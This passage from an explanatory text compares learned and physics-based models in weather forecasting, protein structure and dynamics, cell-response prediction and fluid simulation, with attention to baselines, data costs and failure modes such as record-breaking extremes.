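The argument also fits present AI models poorly. They guess, make mistakes and correct some of them, so they are not consistent formal systems that output only theorems. They can also propose a new axiom, such as the statement that ZFC is consistent, as a mathematician can. Lucas would answer that the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, but so does any enlarged set of axioms that a person adopts.

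Most mathematicians believe that the 230-state machine will never stop, because ZFC describes a coherent picture of sets and a century of use has produced no contradiction. An AI model can reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but neither people nor AI models can prove it from ZFC. Nobody has found a mathematical problem that people can solve but a computer in principle cannot.

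## Simulating the weather: equations and learned models

Weather forecasting offers a direct comparison of two uses of computation, applying known rules and learning from data. Meteorologists have used computers to solve the equations of the atmosphere since 1950. In the past few years, models trained on past weather have forecast the same days, and within about two weeks anyone can check which forecast was closer.

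### Forecasting with equations

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for each cell. It updates these values in time steps of a few minutes, using a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for the wind and other laws for heat and moisture.

For example, a wind of 10 metres a second might blow into a cell at 20°C from a neighbouring cell at 17°C. If the cells are 10 km wide and a step lasts five minutes, the air moves 3 km, so the cooler air fills about three-tenths of the cell. The new temperature is 20 − 0.3 × 3 = 19.1°C. A real model does this calculation in every direction and adds the effects of sunshine, condensation and friction.

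The same calculation shows why a finer grid needs shorter steps. If the cells were 2 km wide, the air would cross one and a half of them in five minutes, and the formula would give 20 − 1.5 × 3 = 15.5°C, colder than either cell. Such errors grow until the forecast is useless. Some models use formulas that stay stable with longer steps, but they also lose accuracy if the steps are too long for the grid.

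Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives 8 times as many cells. Halving the time step as well doubles the number of steps, so the forecast takes about 16 times as much computation. A thousand times more computation therefore makes the cells only about 5.6 times narrower.

Many important processes are still smaller than a cell. The physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the usual baseline for global forecasts, has cells about 9 km wide, and a thunderstorm can be narrower than that. Modellers estimate the storm's average effect from the temperature and humidity of the whole cell, using an approximate formula called a parameterisation.

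The starting state is also uncertain. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre combines measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. The result, called an analysis, is a best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. To allow for errors in the analysis, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states. If a storm develops in 10 of 50 forecasts, they estimate its probability at roughly 20%.

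### Forecasting by learning

A learned simulator learns to predict the weather from data instead of solving these equations. The data are mainly analyses, especially those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made ERA5 by running one version of its physics-based system on decades of old observations. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest model, which learned from ERA5 data for 1959 to 2015 and from ECMWF's operational data for later years. The coarser of the model's two grids represents the weather at one moment with 90 numbers at each of about a million points.

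The model learns to predict six hours of weather from the previous two six-hour periods. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as input, and 60 such steps make a 15-day forecast. Errors can build up over these steps. Rasp and colleagues found that values such as cloud cover sometimes strayed outside the possible range and then became steadily less realistic, so they now reset these values at every step. They also trained the model on runs of up to eight steps, so that it learned to handle errors in its own output.

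Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first learned models produced blurred forecasts because they were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, and the data don't show which. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if right and 20² + 20² = 800 if wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has an error of 10² + 10² = 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though only one town will get rain.

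Newer models produce an ensemble instead. They add random numbers inside the network, so that each run gives a different possible future. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, developed the method behind Google's recent models, and ECMWF uses a similar one. In training, the model makes two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and for each variable and place the training program compares them with the actual value *y* using the score

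½ (|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*| − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|).

Lower scores are better. The first two terms shrink as the forecasts get more accurate, and the last lowers the score when the forecasts differ from each other. A model that always predicts 10 mm for one of the two towns scores 10. If each forecast independently gives the town either 20 mm or nothing, with equal chances, the average score is 5, so blurring the forecast no longer gives the best score.

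### How the scores have changed

GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, was one of the first learned models to outperform ECMWF's best single forecast. The researchers trained it on ERA5 data up to 2017 and tested it on data from 2018. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's forecast on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead that they compared. It made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips.

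Those 1,380 comparisons are far from independent, because temperatures at neighbouring altitudes rise and fall together. The comparisons also used squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. GraphCast still did better in most comparisons after the researchers blurred ECMWF's forecasts to improve their scores.

GenCast, its successor, produced ensembles, so the fair comparison was with ECMWF's ensemble. Price and colleagues reported in *Nature* that GenCast did better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations for 2019. It made each 15-day forecast in about eight minutes by gradually refining random noise. The method behind WeatherNext 3 is faster for a network of the same size because it runs the network only once per forecast step.

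ECMWF began using its learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one in 2025. Lang and Magnusson report that the AIFS ensemble improved some forecasts of conditions above the ground by up to 25%. It was also better at forecasting temperature near the ground, but the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting surface wind and temperatures around 16 km up. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that the next version, introduced in May 2026, brought large improvements at high altitude and had wave-height errors about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based system.

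Microsoft's Aurora, which Bodnar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, also outperformed operational forecasts of air quality and ocean waves. ECMWF had been running Aurora and GraphCast experimentally but stopped when it introduced the new AIFS.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own learned models in December 2025. In early results, the learned ensemble stayed usefully accurate for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics-based one, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA also combines the two in one large ensemble, which consistently outperformed either alone, according to Unofficial Networks (2025). Combining forecasts helps most when their errors differ, so the physics-based model still adds information that the learned one lacks.

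Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with the new AIFS ensemble on live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Above the surface, WeatherNext 3 scored about 10% better on average over the first week. Six weeks is a short test, but the model was also about 5% better than its predecessor over the whole of 2024, which is equivalent to forecasting about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. That gain took little more than a year of work, while physics-based forecasts have traditionally gained about a day per decade. insider.gr's *Google* reports that WeatherNext 3 also came first on a benchmark from the startup Brightband, ahead of learned models from Microsoft, Nvidia and ECMWF and of the traditional US and European forecasts.

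Rasp and colleagues found WeatherNext 3's largest advantage in forecasts of air temperature at weather stations, where it scored up to 40% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at short range. This result needs more caution because WeatherNext 3 was trained on measurements from other stations, whereas the researchers corrected the physics-based forecasts only for altitude. Weather services have used statistics to adjust such forecasts to local conditions for decades, and a forecast adjusted this way would have been a stronger baseline.

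Developers are now extending learned models to longer-range forecasts. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, although chaos limits how far in advance any method can predict a particular day's weather.

### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center first used learned models in its live forecasts in 2025. Its specialists issue an official forecast every six hours during a storm, and after the season the centre compares the official forecasts and those from computer models with what the storms did. The table shows average errors for the Atlantic, converted to kilometres, from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Every row covers the same set of forecasts.

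| Forecast | Position after 1 day | After 3 days | After 5 days | Wind speed after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (learned) | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 27 km/h |
| Official forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 27 km/h |
| ECMWF (physics) | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 55 km/h |
| HAFS-A, a hurricane model (physics) | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 30 km/h |
| NOAA's global model (physics) | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 48 km/h |
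| Simple statistical baseline | 164 km | 544 km | 794 km | 57 km/h |

DeepMind's model had the smallest position error of any forecast in the table up to four days ahead. The specialists who made the official forecast could consult it along with the other models, so the official forecast combines expert judgment with AI and physics. Its positions were more accurate than DeepMind's only at five days ahead. Its wind speeds were as accurate as DeepMind's at three days ahead and slightly more accurate at five.

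In the eastern Pacific the model's advantage in position was larger, with an average error of 162 km after five days against 207 km for the official forecast. Its wind speeds there were less accurate than those of HAFS-A, off by 31 km/h after five days compared with 22 km/h. One season is also a small sample, with only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic comparison, many of them for the same few storms.

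The forecasters trusted the model more in 2026. According to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, they followed it closely from their first forecast for Hurricane Isaias in October, while the forecasts from many physics-based models kept changing and generally showed a weaker storm on a different track. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted the storm would move towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore as a Category 2 hurricane.

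Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center warned in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that individual models can still change their forecasts wildly from one run to the next. Specialists have to decide which models to rely on for a given storm. The hurricane expert Michael Lowry told KJZZ that nobody knows why a learned model gets a forecast right or wrong, which makes that decision harder.

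Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its hurricane model works with grid cells 28 km wide. Meteorologists had assumed that forecasting a hurricane's strength requires a very fine grid, because the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the centre. The paper calls the full explanation an open question. Part of it is probably that the model doesn't have to reproduce the ring of wind on its grid, because it predicts a storm's maximum wind as a separate number, which it learned to do from records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

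### What learned models owe to physics

Daryl Kleist of NOAA told Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, that much of the improvement comes from training on analyses, which are produced mainly by the older physics-based numerical systems. Measurements alone leave large gaps, for example over oceans and at high altitude. The numerical systems fill these gaps with values consistent with the measurements elsewhere and with the laws of motion.

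A learned model can outperform the system that produced its training data because an analysis combines a forecast with fresh measurements. A physics-based forecast for tomorrow includes all the errors of its approximations, but tomorrow's measurements correct many of them in tomorrow's analysis. A model trained to predict that analysis can therefore avoid some errors that the physics-based forecast makes repeatedly.

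Learned models in daily use also get their starting state from the physics-based system. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* confirmed that operational systems still did this in 2026. This dependence can make forecasts worse. Clare and colleagues found that when ECMWF upgraded the method behind its analyses, the first AIFS's errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The input no longer resembled the model's training data, and further training on the new analyses largely solved the problem.

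Google and ECMWF are both trying to reduce this dependence. WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images directly, in addition to an analysis, so it can start a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP forecasts from observations without any analysis, and the centre began moving it to real-time operation in November 2026. But physics-based methods are still being used to produce training data. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announced a successor to ERA5 covering more than 75 years, with the first part due towards the end of 2027.

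### Where learned models fail

Even learned models that no longer blur their forecasts can underpredict a storm's heaviest rain. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson show that ECMWF's two ensembles predicted an extreme event days ahead but too little rain, and that the learned one fell further short. Its grid cells were about 30 km wide, compared with 9 km for the other. Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities only for amounts up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare in their data for reliable scores. A high ranking on such tests therefore doesn't show that a model can predict floods.

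Record-breaking weather is harder still for learned models, because their training data by definition contain nothing as extreme for that place. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast and two Chinese learned models with ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and the more the weather exceeded the previous record, the larger their errors were. The physics-based model has an advantage here because its equations apply in the same way at 45°C whether or not a place has ever been that hot.

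Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing all hurricanes of Categories 3 to 5 from the training data of Nvidia's FourCastNet. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the data on strong storms for only one ocean region, the model had some success forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

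This may explain why DeepMind's model succeeded with Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. KSL reports that the Hurricane Center, relying largely on the model, predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5 when its winds were only 80 miles an hour. Melissa was a disaster for Jamaica, but the worldwide storm records used in training included other hurricanes of that strength. The model's success therefore doesn't show how well it would predict a storm stronger than any on record. Learned models don't always underestimate heat either. During a hot spell in France in April 2025, AIFS's forecasts were closer to the measured temperatures than those of the physics-based ensemble, which were too low.

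A forecast can also score well and still be physically wrong. In the first version of AIFS, air near the top of the modelled atmosphere rose and sank too fast, and the circulation in which air rises in the tropics and sinks further north and south didn't form properly. Clare and colleagues corrected both problems in version 2, but the usual scores did not improve as a result. Those scores measure the error in each variable separately, so they can miss a fault in how the variables relate to each other.

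WeatherNext 3 has faults of this kind. Its training rewards accuracy at each place and time separately, and Rasp and colleagues say this lets the model "cheat" on how places and times relate. Individual forecasts contain faint hexagons, left by the network's internal grid, and temperatures at weather stations can jump at the boundary between two six-hour steps. The faults mostly disappear in statistics of the whole ensemble, such as the median. The researchers found no general loss of accuracy for rain over larger areas, which matters for floods.

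### Climates unlike the past

A learned model trained only on weather since 1959 may be unreliable in a much warmer world. Hybrid models are designed to avoid this by keeping the known physics. In NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues at Google presented in *Nature* in 2024, a conventional program solves the equations for large-scale motion, and a neural network replaces the approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. The researchers trained the two parts together, so the network learned corrections that work well with the solver.

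NeuralGCM's ensemble was about as accurate as ECMWF's for forecasts of up to 15 days, though it used a much coarser grid. The researchers also ran 37 simulations intended to cover 40 years each, and 22 finished without breaking down. When they warmed the sea surface by 1 or 2°C, the simulated atmosphere responded much as climate scientists expect, but at 4°C it behaved unrealistically. The equations for large-scale motion still held, but the network had to estimate clouds in conditions absent from its training data.

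Climate emulators learn from the output of physics-based climate models and predict, for example, how much a region will warm if the world emits a certain amount of carbon dioxide. An emulator produces a prediction in seconds, while a full climate model may run for weeks. In *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) compared neural-network emulators with a simple baseline that assumes local changes are proportional to global warming. The baseline outperformed ClimaX, a neural network with 100 million weights, on three of four variables, including temperature and rainfall.

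Part of the reason was that the benchmark averaged only three climate simulations for each emissions scenario, so random variation hid the more complicated patterns. When the researchers used averages of 50 simulations from the physics-based model, the simple method remained better for temperature, but a neural network could outperform it for rainfall because it had more data to learn from.

However well these emulators score, they can only be as accurate about the future as the climate models they imitate. Forecasters check a weather model's results against measurements every day, but nobody can check a climate forecast for 2080 until then.

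### More computation or less

Learned models take far less computation to make a forecast than physics-based ones. Jacobs reports that NOAA's learned model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. When ECMWF launched the AIFS ensemble, it estimated that the system used about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based one.

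Some of that saving comes from the coarser grid. If halving the grid spacing takes 16 times as much computation, a physics-based model would also need about 120 times less computation with 30 km cells than with 9 km cells. So on equal grids, the saving might be closer to ten times than to a thousand. But a physics-based model loses accuracy on a coarser grid, whereas AIFS is more accurate on most measures despite its coarser grid.

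These figures also exclude training. WeatherNext 3 needed about 14 chip-years, roughly a sixteenth of AlphaProof's main training, ignoring differences between the chips. One 15-day forecast takes four chips about 6.3 minutes, and an ensemble has 64 forecasts. If Google runs a full ensemble every hour, it keeps about 27 chips busy constantly, and after around six months the forecasts will have used more compute than training did.

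Producing the training data cost far more. Weather services had to spend decades launching satellites, staffing weather stations and running physics-based models on supercomputers before anyone could train GraphCast. Learned models reuse that work, so their low cost doesn't mean someone could have produced the same forecasts cheaply from the start.

Some of the saved computation now goes into larger ensembles. DeepMind's hurricane model made 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and makes 1,000 in 2026, each in under a minute on one chip. An outcome to which the model gives a 1% chance has a 60% probability of appearing in none of 50 forecasts, but will appear in about ten of 1,000. The larger ensemble helps forecasters see rare dangers that the model can produce. If the model can't produce a storm stronger than those in its training data, running more forecasts won't reveal one.

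## Molecules, cells and fluids: learned models and the data they need

Weather forecasters could train their models on decades of worldwide records, but most sciences have much less data. The number of examples a model needs depends on the number of variables, and in the worst case it grows too fast for anyone to collect enough.

### How many examples a model needs

Suppose a chemist wants to predict the yield of a reaction from settings such as temperature, pressure and the amount of each ingredient. A model with no chemistry built into it needs examples close to every combination of settings it may be given. If the chemist divides the range of each setting into ten parts, four settings give 10,000 combinations to cover, and a hundred settings give 10¹⁰⁰.

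Fewer examples are enough if the yield changes smoothly, because each one then gives information about a wider area around it. The statistician Charles Stone worked out in 1982 how much this helps, a result that *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) summarises. Let *s* be the smoothness of the function, which is roughly how many times one can differentiate it. With *n* examples, the typical error of the best general method shrinks like

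*n*^(−*s*/(2*s* + *d*)).

Halving the error therefore takes 2 to the power (2*s* + *d*)/*s* times as many examples. When *s* is 2, that means 16 times as many for four settings and 2⁵² times as many, or about 4.5 million billion, for a hundred settings.

No method can guarantee faster improvement for every function of that smoothness. A bigger computer doesn't help, because the limit comes from how little information the examples contain. Neural networks can reach Stone's rate, but *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) points out that they can't avoid the problem without further assumptions about the function.

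Like NP-hardness, this result describes the hardest cases, and many real relationships are much easier to learn. If the yield is a sum of a hundred separate effects, one for each setting, the *d* in the formula becomes 1, as *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) explains. Halving the error then takes fewer than six times as many examples, however many settings there are. If only three of the hundred settings matter, halving the error takes about 11 times as many. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) lists other helpful structures, including functions computed in stages that each combine only a few quantities. Deep networks suit these functions well because they also compute in stages.

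Physical systems often have further structure. An atom responds mainly to the atoms near it, so a model can learn how small neighbourhoods behave and reuse that knowledge throughout a large molecule. One calculation on 1,000 atoms then provides 1,000 examples instead of one. Turning a molecule round doesn't change its energy, so a model with this symmetry built in doesn't have to learn each orientation separately.

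### AlphaFold

AlphaFold gets many of its clues about a protein's shape from evolution, by looking up related proteins in other species. If two of a protein's building blocks touch, a mutation that enlarges one may survive only when another mutation shrinks its neighbour. Building blocks that tend to change together are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein.

AlphaFold's network learned from the known structures how to turn such clues into a position for each atom. A protein's sequence of building blocks is much cheaper to determine than its structure, and public databases already held hundreds of millions of sequences.

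In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

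Because AlphaFold doesn't simulate folding, it can't show how a protein reaches its final shape or how long that takes. It usually gives one shape for a protein, although many proteins work by switching between several. It is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, because it then has less evolutionary evidence to use.

### Learned forces between atoms

Researchers use molecular dynamics to simulate how a protein moves. A program computes the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly according to Newton's laws, and repeats. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* explains that this is slow because the time steps are measured in femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a microsecond therefore takes about 10⁹ steps, and a millisecond about 10¹².

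The forces between atoms depend on how the electrons behave. The usual quantum method for estimating this, density functional theory, takes computing time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as long. Most protein simulations instead use simple formulas that treat chemical bonds like springs. These are fast, but they generally can't describe reactions in which bonds break.

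Learned forces combine some of the accuracy of the quantum method with much of the speed of the formulas. Researchers run quantum calculations on many small groups of atoms and train a network to reproduce the energies and forces. Many of these networks compute the total energy by adding one contribution per atom, each depending only on atoms within a few ångströms, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

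Smith, Isayev and Roitberg showed in 2017 that such a network can handle molecules larger than any in its training data. They trained their network, ANI-1, on molecules with up to eight atoms other than hydrogen, and it remained accurate for molecules with up to 54 atoms in total. Chemists usually count an energy as accurate if it is within about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of the correct value. That accuracy is good enough for many purposes, but if a protein at body temperature spends 25 times as long closed as open, a model with a 1 kcal/mol error might predict 5 times or 125 times.

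Producing the training data can take an enormous amount of computation. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million quantum calculations made with density functional theory. The calculations took six billion processor-hours, or almost 700,000 years on a single processor. A network trained on such data can work about 10,000 times faster than density functional theory, but its accuracy depends on the calculations, which contain errors. Networks that use information only about nearby atoms can also miss electrical forces that act over longer distances.

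### Protein motion without the steps

Even with faster force calculations, simulating a millisecond still takes about a trillion sequential steps. BioEmu, which Microsoft Research introduced in 2024, avoids these steps by refining random noise into a possible shape of the protein. Each run generates one shape, and shapes that the protein adopts often should appear often across runs.

According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, Microsoft trained BioEmu on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion and on laboratory measurements of protein stability. At one femtosecond per step, the simulations would have needed over 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. Once trained, BioEmu can produce thousands of protein shapes an hour on one graphics chip.

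BioEmu's developers report an error of about 1 kcal/mol in predicting the energy difference between a protein's main shapes and how a single mutation affects its stability. This figure does not apply to predictions of how strongly a drug binds to a protein or how quickly the protein changes shape. The developers also warn against assuming the same accuracy for proteins unlike those in the training data. Because BioEmu produces separate shapes in no particular order, it can't show how a protein gets from one to another.

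Researchers can generate more training data for BioEmu or a learned force field by running more simulations or quantum calculations, which rest on well-understood physics. Nobody has equations that could generate such data for a whole cell.

### Cell models and simple baselines

A human cell has about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins, and a change in the activity of one gene can affect many others. Testing every pair of genes would take about 200 million experiments, so a model that could predict the results would be useful. Biologists measure a gene's activity by counting the RNA copies that a cell makes from it. Several research groups have trained large models on these counts from millions of cells, hoping the models would learn how genes influence one another.

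In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five of these large models and two other neural networks. They used data from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. They trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs.

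One baseline combined the effects of the two single changes. If increasing gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and increasing gene B triples it, the baseline predicts that increasing both will multiply it by six. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline, which used no data on pairs.

The baseline cannot predict interactions, in which two changes together have an effect that one wouldn't expect from either alone, so the models should have had an advantage there. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, but no model was better at finding them than a second baseline, which always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and were seldom right when they did.

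In another test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes that were left unchanged in the training data. None consistently did better than predicting the average effect of the changes in that data. The best method was a simple linear model trained on similar experiments in a different type of cell. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. Data from such cells show which genes tend to be active together, but not which gene affects which.

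The four datasets all came from cancer cells, so the results may not apply to other cells. The researchers asked the models' developers to check their code, so misuse of the models is a less likely explanation for the results. *Systema* also found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

### Replies to the critics

Some researchers think the tests were at fault. Most genes hardly respond to any particular genetic change, so predicting little or no response can give a small average error. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* examined 13 measures on 14 datasets and found that common ones, including squared error, were often bad at separating good predictions from uninformative ones. On better measures, the neural networks outperformed the average and the linear model,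 and sometimes even the baseline that combines single effects.

The amount of data also matters. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (2026), Cole, Huizing and colleagues at GenBio AI, a company that develops cell models, compared more than 600 models. They too found little advantage over simple baselines on the leukaemia data, but clear differences on a larger collection with about 2,000 changed genes in each of four cell types. For one cell type, the best method closed 77% of the gap between the accuracy of predicting the average and the best accuracy that experimental error allows.

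That method represented each gene using a network of known interactions between proteins, then averaged the effects of changing the most similar genes. It didn't need a large neural network trained on cells. The ten best ways of representing genes all used knowledge that biologists had already collected. This result supports using AI in cell biology, but it doesn't show that a model can learn how a cell works just by training on more RNA counts.

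Jessica Theodoris, who helped create Geneformer, one of the models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested, has a different objection. She said in Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026) that such models are mainly valuable for suggesting directions nobody had considered. Geneformer had identified genes that might be useful in treating heart disease, and experiments on heart cells supported the idea. A model can be useful in this way even if its average prediction is poor, as long as someone tests its suggestions.

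### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, started an annual contest to settle such disputes with new data. In 2025 it measured about 300,000 human stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes. Teams received some of the results and had to predict the rest. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that over 1,200 teams took part, and that almost all the models had a larger average error than the baseline.

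They did better at identifying which genes would respond and at distinguishing the effects of different changes. The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. But teams could raise one of the scores by exaggerating the size of their predictions.

The 2026 contest was harder. As Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains, teams had to predict changes in cell types for which they had seen only undisturbed examples. They could train on any other data, and scoring used six measures, which made it harder to exploit.

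DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the DNA-sequencing company Illumina won Arc's virtual cell competition with a score of 0.44, while the second team scored 0.33. The leading teams all started from real experiments on other types of cell and adjusted the results for the new cells. They could do this because almost all of the 300 test genes had already appeared in public experiments. Illumina credits its success to a new algorithm and to its own data on genetic changes in more than 200 types of cell.

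Two independent researchers came second by carefully combining 222 public datasets, without using a large pretrained model. The third-placed team used one trained on more than 37 million cells, but it also combined the model's predictions with data from earlier experiments and corrected the predictions statistically.

All of the leading models had trouble predicting how different types of cell respond differently to the same genetic change. On a scale where 1 means identical, the measured effects of the same change in different types of cell had a similarity of 0.55, but the ten best models predicted similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models also predicted that too many genes would respond. A typical change significantly affected 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said the models did not yet add much to real measurements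 from another type of cell.

Larger datasets may not solve this unless the measurements also improve. *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning* (Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,670 models and found that measurement noise limited their performance independently of dataset size and model size. Models of protein sequences were robust to noise, but models of gene activity were not. According to the company Cellular Intelligence, whose researchers worked on the study, many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. Measuring each cell more thoroughly may therefore be a better use of money than measuring more cells.

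In early December 2026 Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a model trained on 564 million cell states. It predicts only how a cell's response will differ from the average response, so it can't score well by repeating the average. Google's *CellGemma* reports that the model was the only one in the company's study to beat the average in all 32 tests. This is progress, but the average is easier to beat than measurements from another type of cell, which the leading teams in the Arc contest used.

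Google also used CellGemma to search nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise. Several of the drugs it picked worked in laboratory tests, and after treatment, the immune cells eliminated cancer cells that they couldn't eliminate before. Google did not publish a success rate for a list chosen by experts, so it's hard to tell how much the model improved the search.

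### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Fluids seem much better suited to learned models than cells do. Physicists have known the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, and conventional programs can solve them to produce as many training examples as computing time allows. But a learned solver also has to compete with those programs.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) covers 82 papers that compared learned and conventional solvers for equations related to fluids, either on speed or on the computation they needed. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that the learned solver was better. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 papers (79%) had used a weak baseline.

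A common mistake was to compare a fast but rough learned solver with the slow, precise program that had produced its training data. That program can also run faster, with less accuracy, on a coarser grid. For a two-dimensional flow, making the cells eight times wider and the time steps eight times longer reduces the work by a factor of 8³, or 512. A comparison that ignored accuracy could therefore show a 500-fold speedup without any machine learning. Other researchers compared their solvers with conventional methods that were much slower than the best available.

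McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, and the conventional method won in seven. One learned solver that its developers had described as 80 times faster was slightly slower. Another, reported as 12 times faster, was at least 35 times slower. The most widely cited solver was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of a thousand.

Researchers also tend to leave out unfavorable results. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation and usually take much longer than conventional solvers. Only 8% mentioned the comparison of speed or computation in their summary, compared with 80% of the papers that claimed an advantage.

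The review covered papers up to April 2023 and excluded weather models. Since then, researchers have built larger shared tests, such as the Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations released in 2024. These make it easier to compare learned solvers with one another, but they don't show whether any of them is better than a good conventional program.

Physics-informed networks are better suited to finding singularities in equations for fluids. In 2025 Google DeepMind and several mathematicians, including Tristan Buckmaster, used them to find new ones. These singularities are unstable, so in an ordinary simulation the slightest error pushes the flow away from them. With the networks, the researchers could search for the whole solution at once instead of following the flow step by step.

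### When a learned model is worth training

A learned model can gain more when the existing method is slow or weak. The quantum method for calculating forces is so slow that a network can save a great deal of time even if it is far less efficient than its developers claim. A good program for a simple two-dimensional flow may finish in seconds, which leaves a learned model little time to save. Before AlphaFold, finding a protein's structure could take months or years of laboratory work. CASP tested predictions against unpublished structures, so comparison with a weak baseline could not exaggerate AlphaFold's accuracy.

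Producing training data also takes computation. If a company runs 10,000 simulations to train a solver, it saves computation only if it would otherwise have to run more than 10,000 further simulations, even if the solver is perfectly accurate and takes no computation to run. The enormous amount of computation behind a collection such as Open Molecules 2025 is easier to justify because many laboratories can use the data.

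Even an imperfect cell model could be worthwhile, because experiments are slow and a better list of candidates would let researchers skip some of them. The main obstacle is the shortage of reliable data on how cells respond when experimenters change them, and only more experiments can provide that data. Infobae reports that in October 2026 the research organisation Biohub announced almost $2 billion in commitments for cell data and models. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, still expects virtual cells to take many years to work as scientists hope.

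## Chaos and systems with no shortcut

More experiments would improve cell models, but some systems stay hard to forecast even with the right equations and excellent measurements. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the measured starting state grow until they spoil the forecast. The weather is the best-studied example.

### The forecast horizon

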